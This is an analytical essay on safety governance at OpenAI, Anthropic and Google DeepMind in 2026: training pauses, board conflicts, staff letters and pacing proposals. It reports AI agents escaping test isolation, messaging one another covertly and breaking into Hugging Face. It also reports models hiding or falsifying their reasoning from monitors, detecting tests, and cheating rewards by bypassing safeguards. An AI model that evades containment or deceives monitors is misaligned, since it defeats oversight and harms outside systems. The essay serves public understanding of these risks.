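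OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires assessments of each dangerous capability, which specialists anywhere in the company can supply. OpenAI could therefore have made the change that the Financial Times described without amending the framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pause

The attack grew out of tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company meant its agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, to stay isolated from the internet and each other. The agents found flaws in a shared software service and used them to get online and leave one another messages. From 10 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board, but the leaders who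 dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about it. OpenAI uncovered the attack after a security alert on 19 July, and California later sued the company over it.

OpenAI's management stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced these measures on 18 August, when the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

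OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. On 7 August it had concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which gave it another reason to act. The Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards at that level. Forlini writes that it committed the company to pausing, which is not strictly accurate, but a company without adequate safeguards may have little choice except to stop. Part of the pause may therefore have been compliance with an existing rule.

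As well as moving deadlines, OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. The Deep View reported that Altman told the journalist Alex Heath the company had also redirected a significant amount of computing power. Research jobs had to move to more secure systems before they could resume, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. Two years earlier, according to Fortune's sources, OpenAI's safety researchers could not get the chips they asked for.

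Before July, OpenAI monitored the jobs it considered riskiest, but not the tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. This takes an extra 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run, so OpenAI's total bill presumably rises by a smaller percentage. If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which might have helped an engineer who noticed something odd in May.

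Some of this monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Forlini pointed out that, according to research by Anthropic and others, this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims. The monitoring has some support from OpenAI's own analysis, which found that the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI did this analysis after the attack and had tuned the monitor to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved.

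### The second pause and the new rules

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, this time for its most capable models, and also stopped evaluating them. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had accessed government websites without permission, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* cited an OpenAI incident report that tied the pause to a model's separate escape on 20 September. The escape seems the more likely trigger, since the pause began that day, but OpenAI disclosed both problems at around the same time, and either would have been embarrassing so soon after July.

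OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to decide how much confidence was enough. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, had welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, should not be a fixed delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she wanted companies to take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard. A flexible pause avoids unnecessary delay, but how strict it is depends on the people who decide when to end it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that this would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from inside a company. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, which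 would have given even an executive focused on growth a reason to slow down.

The written rules came later than the changes in practice. Most of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting that summer, dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. On 28 September the company called for safety documentation that would ideally amount to safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" because it did not expect to match the rigour of those industries yet, and it was still drafting a framework to make the practices official. Fixing the problem before writing the policy makes sense in an emergency, but until the policy exists, managers can drop the measures as easily as they introduced them, and outsiders have no agreed standard to hold those managers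 to.

### Does putting safety under research help?

OpenAI's investigation of the break-in provides some good evidence in favour of the merger. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Many of the remedies are therefore changes to training. For example, OpenAI is expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. Safety staff with a say over training can introduce such graders early. If they see the model only shortly before release, they can add filters or ask for a delay, but the model has already learned the bad behaviour.

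If SiliconSnark's account is right, Chen was already in charge of both safety and research in May, when the warning failed to reach the group that needed it. If so, the failure is weak evidence for integration, since sharing a boss evidently did not prevent it.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* objects more to the new structure than to Heidecke's departure. Chen is responsible for producing better models quickly, and Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. When the two conflict, she can decide between them without having to tell Altman or the board. Jain works only on safety, but she is two levels below Chen, took the post on an interim basis, and has nobody above her whose only job is to raise objections.

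In late September, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that its own researchers had raised. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence at seemingly impossible tasks had also contributed to the July break-in. The delay was only a partial test, but the safety staff had apparently learned from the break-in and could still hold up a valuable product.

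The timing of the delay makes it weaker evidence of Jain's influence. OpenAI announced it during the company's second pause and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when launching a model with known problems would have been unusually damaging. A delay in an ordinary month, with a rival about to release something better, would be stronger evidence. Less than two weeks later, the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, which may have made others more hesitant to object.

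The two sides of this argument are partly compatible. Banks put risk analysts alongside their traders but usually also have a chief risk officer with direct access to the board. OpenAI could likewise leave most safety staff within research and let Jain take objections directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. She could then bypass Glaese and Chen without giving up influence over training.

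### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has long placed much of its safety work inside research. When Leike joined from OpenAI in May 2024 to lead a new alignment team, he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. The objection to OpenAI's merger therefore also applies to Anthropic, at least for that period. One difference is that in 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, was in the policy department under the co-founder Jack Clark, so its testers did not have to take bad news to a research manager first.

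The companies also responded differently to the summer's incidents. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. They had not broken out of a closed environment; staff had mistakenly left them with internet access. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or more confidence in similar ones. The pause does not prove that OpenAI was more cautious, since it may have needed one because its earlier precautions had failed.

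In early 2024, Google DeepMind combined several groups into an AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan, a researcher from the University of California, Berkeley. It included people studying the long-term risks of AGI and people making the current Gemini models safer. This gives the long-term researchers a way to influence the products, much as OpenAI's merger is meant to. A model also had to satisfy Google's corporate councils, not only the staff who assessed it.

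DeepMind's AGI safety researchers reported in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Kokotajlo gave his estimate of the losses at OpenAI in the same month. Both had reasons to choose striking numbers, since the researchers were trying to recruit and Kokotajlo was criticising a former employer. They may also have defined safety work differently. Still, some people who left OpenAI joined competitors. Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, followed him in August.

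## What happens when boards or staff oppose the chief executive?

Employees who disagree with a chief executive usually have to persuade him or leave, while a board can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week. This is still the best evidence on whether a board can restrain the head of a frontier developer.

### Altman's dismissal and return

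At the time, OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company. Investors had no vote, and Silicon UK noted that even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no direct say in governance. The directors were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company: the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Any four of the six could remove the chief executive.

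Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, and on Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that they had lost confidence in him, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned the same day, as did Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

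Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision, but on Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

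Late on 21 November the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, whom Fortune described as the directors focused on AGI safety, gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

### What witnesses told the court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Several participants in the crisis testified at the trial in spring 2026, and the public learned far more about Altman's dismissal than the board had explained. Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

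Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page document he prepared at the board's request, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He told the court that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to the same story as carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

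Murati's recorded testimony supported part of this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Fortune (2026) reported that she listed Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. She had also learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, noted that this had not surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

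These accounts agree on the central complaint, and Sutskever wrote his down before the dismissal. But Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever also has a reason to protect OpenAI, since he still owned a stake worth around $7 billion, according to Calcalist.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled anyone.

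Altman's best defence is an earlier review of his dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary. A breakdown of trust can itself be a safety problem, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them what the models can do.

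### Why the board lost

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed". After Microsoft offered every employee a job, the board could have lost nearly all of the researchers it was supposed to oversee if it had kept to its decision.

The board's silence made this worse. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The directors had 52 pages of material and could have published some of it, though they may have wanted to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check, and their own money depended on the outcome.

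The 2023 crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to delay a dangerous model. The directors were not trying to stop a training run or a release. If they had ordered a month's delay and published the test results behind it, they would have been asking much less of the staff, and Microsoft would have had little reason to offer anyone a job. OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee could order such a delay. If Altman refused, though, the directors would have to fall back on threatening to dismiss him, and he would know that the last attempt ended in his reinstatement. The staff might not back him a second time, since most of them joined after 2023.

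### A staff letter that executives signed

Employees decided the outcome in 2023 by threatening to leave. On 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of several companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It contained no threat. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

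The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that this was why so many people could sign it, including some who thought it was too early to slow down. The letter had 1,224 signatures when he wrote, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 a few days later. The figures below come from Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which Mowshowitz reproduced.

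| Company | Signatures | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn | Prominent signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jan Leike |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen, Saachi Jain |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Anca Dragan, Jasjeet Sekhon |
| Meta | Not in the count | Not in the count | Shengjia Zhao, Dawn Song, Summer Yue |

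LinkedIn tends to overstate the size of a company's staff, so the true shares are probably higher. OpenAI's total later reached 394. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI conspicuously absent. His list of prominent names includes neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, although OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company.

Employees normally address a petition to their employer. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. "Pacing the Frontier" also began among staff, but it asked the government to act, so Amodei could sign it without changing anything at Anthropic. Once he, Pachocki and Chen had signed, the letter became closer to a joint request from the industry and no longer measured opposition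 to management. Executives could later cite it as a reason not to slow down alone.

The executives' signatures still had some value to the staff. A manager can hardly treat worry about the pace of development as disloyal when the chief scientist has put his name to it. The executives also could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter understated the danger and should have talked about stopping. Other critics suspected the signatories of exaggerating their products' power or of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. Even if the signatories were sincere, the letter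 may not have been useful. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post doubted that it would influence the US government, and pointed out that the 2023 letter had worked because it put pressure on OpenAI's own board.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to behave as responsibly. He urged other researchers to consider whether to call for different conditions.

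His evidence was weaker than his language. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he acknowledged that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also described models that detect when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. He left after only four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). Giving up those shares counts against the suspicion that he was promoting the company, though he still owned OpenAI shares.

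The reaction inside Anthropic was more informative than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. He thought commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies going despite these worries.

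Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, noted that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The company's case against Coxon is that if cautious developers dropped out, less cautious ones would build the same systems. Coxon had already described that argument in his post as the belief that keeps Anthropic's staff in the race. He and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether it justifies continuing.

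Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations over safety or mass statements by staff since 2023, including Coxon's resignation. More than 100 million people saw his posts, far more than had noticed most of the earlier resignations and statements. On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic had already offered. The Hugging Face investigation had already created pressure for such access, so Coxon deserves little of the credit.

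### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing".

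OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said it had investigated and found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company did not publish the specific violations, but it told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there was a pattern of misconduct. It also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

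The three gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about Astra's reasoning becoming harder to monitor, and argued that the leak had damaged their own work. They also described what they understood to be the grounds for each dismissal:

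- **Korbak** wrote on X that he was told, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He answered that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and that senior people supported the work.
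- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

An outsider cannot tell which side is right. Companies often withhold the details of a dismissal to protect privacy or their position in court, so OpenAI's silence is not evidence of a pretext. The three may have both raised valuable concerns and broken a rule. They concede in their letter that policies for the METR investigation "were being developed in real time", which could explain why an employee and a manager each believed they were following them. METR, which could have clarified Korbak's case, declined to comment.

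OpenAI's research leaders told staff in a memo that they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company and setting out how employees may work with them. They also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Staff need to know what the three did wrong to decide whether to believe this. An employee who talks to METR still needs to know which details are safe to share, and the cautious choice is to share less. The Safety and Security Committee could reduce this fear by examining the files and announcing whether it agreed with the decision, even if it kept the details private.

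OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He gave a different account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* examines at length. Early in 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Each dismissal may have been justified, but together they give employees reason to expect closer scrutiny of their own conduct if they object.

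### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

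The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced internal models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it, so those people can no longer rely on reading it to detect cheating.

The report had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a report of this kind, but they were anonymous, and some may have spoken because they were unusually worried. "Many employees" could mean a large part of the safety staff or a small part of the whole company. The report is therefore better evidence of a serious argument than of how many people were on each side.

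Several employees also complained that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and might choose profit over safety. Marks, by contrast, observed that concern rises with seniority. Both could be accurate, because an executive can sincerely fear AI in general while knowing less than the testers about how a particular model has recently behaved.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some insiders favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies, but Anthropic challenged that idea. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills, adding that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic's objection is strong, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. In their replies,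 neither company specified a test failure that would cancel a model's release or offered staff any say in the decision.

### What gives staff leverage

Researchers have power over executives because few people can do their work and rivals are eager to hire them. Fortune (2026) reported that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Murati leads, left together in January 2026 to return to OpenAI. An executive who ignores such researchers can lose them within days. Safety researchers have less of this power if the company could meet its next launch date without them. A manager who found them inconvenient may even welcome their departure. If they join a competitor, they improve safety there, but their old colleagues lose an ally.

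Owning shares in the company, however, discourages employees from opposing the chief executive. Those who leave early give up their unvested shares, as Coxon did, and those who stay have a reason to avoid anything that would lower the share price. This financial interest helped turn OpenAI's staff against its board in 2023. Anthropic's stock-market listing may weaken the effect, because employees who can sell their shares depend less on the company's future.

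Confidentiality terms limit what staff can tell people outside the company. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind protested that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns externally, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI had also told departing staff that they could lose vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, a practice it dropped that May after a public outcry. Ordinary secrecy rules still apply, and the details that would show a model is dangerous are often trade secrets. Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but employees have to judge in advance whether it covers theirs.

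Staff who work with outside evaluators are especially at risk of dismissal, because their job requires them to share sensitive information and a mistake can look like a leak. OpenAI has no recognised union to argue their case. Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose leverage over time, which seems likely if models take over more of the research. He urged them to organise while the companies still need them.

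## What plans do the leaders say they are following?

Several AI company leaders argue, in some form, that the technology is coming anyway, so a responsible company should be among the first to build it. Jacob Coxon rejected this argument when he left Anthropic. The leaders' published plans go beyond it, and can be compared on four questions: what the main danger is, what will reduce it, why the company must be at the frontier, and what would make it stop. Dario Amodei has written the most about all four, while some of his rivals have barely addressed the last.

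### Dario Amodei's race to the top

Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up the search for treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work in the field. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

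A careful company does nothing, however, about the models its competitors build. Amodei's answer is the race to the top, his theory that one company's responsible practice pushes its rivals to match it. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The pressure on rivals is supposed to come through several channels:

- Anthropic publishes a safety technique and other companies adopt it. Its Constitutional AI method, for example, trains a model to follow a written document of values and principles, and Amodei says other companies have taken up aspects of it.
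- Responsible practices attract talented researchers, which gives the companies that lose them a reason to copy the practices.
- Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

Amodei describes the recruitment channel most fully. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting thousands of people.

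Anthropic's case for working at the frontier predates these essays and begins with the argument that Coxon rejected. Lawfare quotes the company calling this strategy a "calculated bet". The race to the top adds a second reason, since a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that a company that is not in the lead can still raise rivals' standards, though less powerfully, so his theory does not strictly require Anthropic to be first.

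A third reason is China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei believes a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking, so trying to solve alignment by studying them would, he writes, have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

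Amodei was still wary of strong government action in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is about what he calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thought it might be only one or two years away.

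The essay groups the dangers under five headings. An AI system might act against its makers' intentions. Individuals might use one to cause mass destruction, and governments or companies might use one to seize power. AI could also put many people out of work, and very rapid change could have unforeseen side effects.

Even so, Amodei wanted laws to impose the least burden necessary. He argued that laws coerce people who doubt the danger and might be right, and that extreme demands had already caused a political backlash. He preferred limited rules while society looked for evidence that would justify stronger ones. Quartz reported that his templates were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents. He was much less restrained about China, and opposed selling it any chips.

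By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, which developers call recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought a more skilled group of agents with the same disregard for its limits could do catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe ones.

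The new models also changed Amodei's view of what a slowdown could achieve. Researchers can now study deception and cheating directly, in systems that do these things. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

### Three steps for pacing the frontier

Amodei's September 12 essay proposed three steps. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they had, but he did not ask them to halt training.

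1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
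3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China, while keeping their export controls and facing up to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Companies and governments could take these steps out of order, but the first makes the others easier to trust, because it is hard to verify a promise to slow down without people inside the company. Amodei borrowed the idea of embedding evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and has since begun working with them.

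### Five principles for legislation

Part 2 followed on 30 November and turned the plan into an outline for a law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
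2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law extends Anthropic's voluntary commitment to every frontier developer.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits for a fixed time before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency blocks a company from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

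Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. His condition is that officials follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies already use models for mundane jobs like writing code that filters training data. At the other, a model builds its own successor, which builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. He calls this "full RSI". He thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

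His waiting period would draw a line between the two. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the agency could lengthen it substantially. Under the shortest version, a company that finished training a much stronger model on 1 March could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models until 30 April. The aim is to keep each new model from immediately speeding up development of the next.

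In September, Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle: capping the computing power that companies may spend on making models more capable, and setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap would slow careful and careless companies equally. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that thresholds combined with the power to block training would come close to requiring a licence to train.

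The proposed law would mainly set minimum standards, so American states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on AI chips. He argues that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

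### What Anthropic is doing without a law

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it straight away. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) noted that this is well below the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei called the 14-day period an experiment and said it might grow longer.

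The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. It wants the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests.

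Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, a judgement the company would make itself. He also makes a more concrete commitment, to delay a single training run beyond January if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety and security.

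### Sam Altman: learning through gradual release

In Altman's original plan, releasing AI is a safety measure. He argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, that OpenAI should release a series of gradually more powerful systems. People, institutions and laws would then have time to adapt, and the company would learn from how the public used and misused its models. He feared a sudden jump to a very powerful system that nobody had any experience with.

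This also gave Altman a reason to start early. He thought it would be safest if AGI arrived early and progress after that was slow. If the world waited, chips would accumulate, and a developer that finally worked out how to build AGI could use them all at once. Researchers call such a stockpile a compute overhang. Altman also expected that leading companies might one day need outside reviews before training, and an agreement to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

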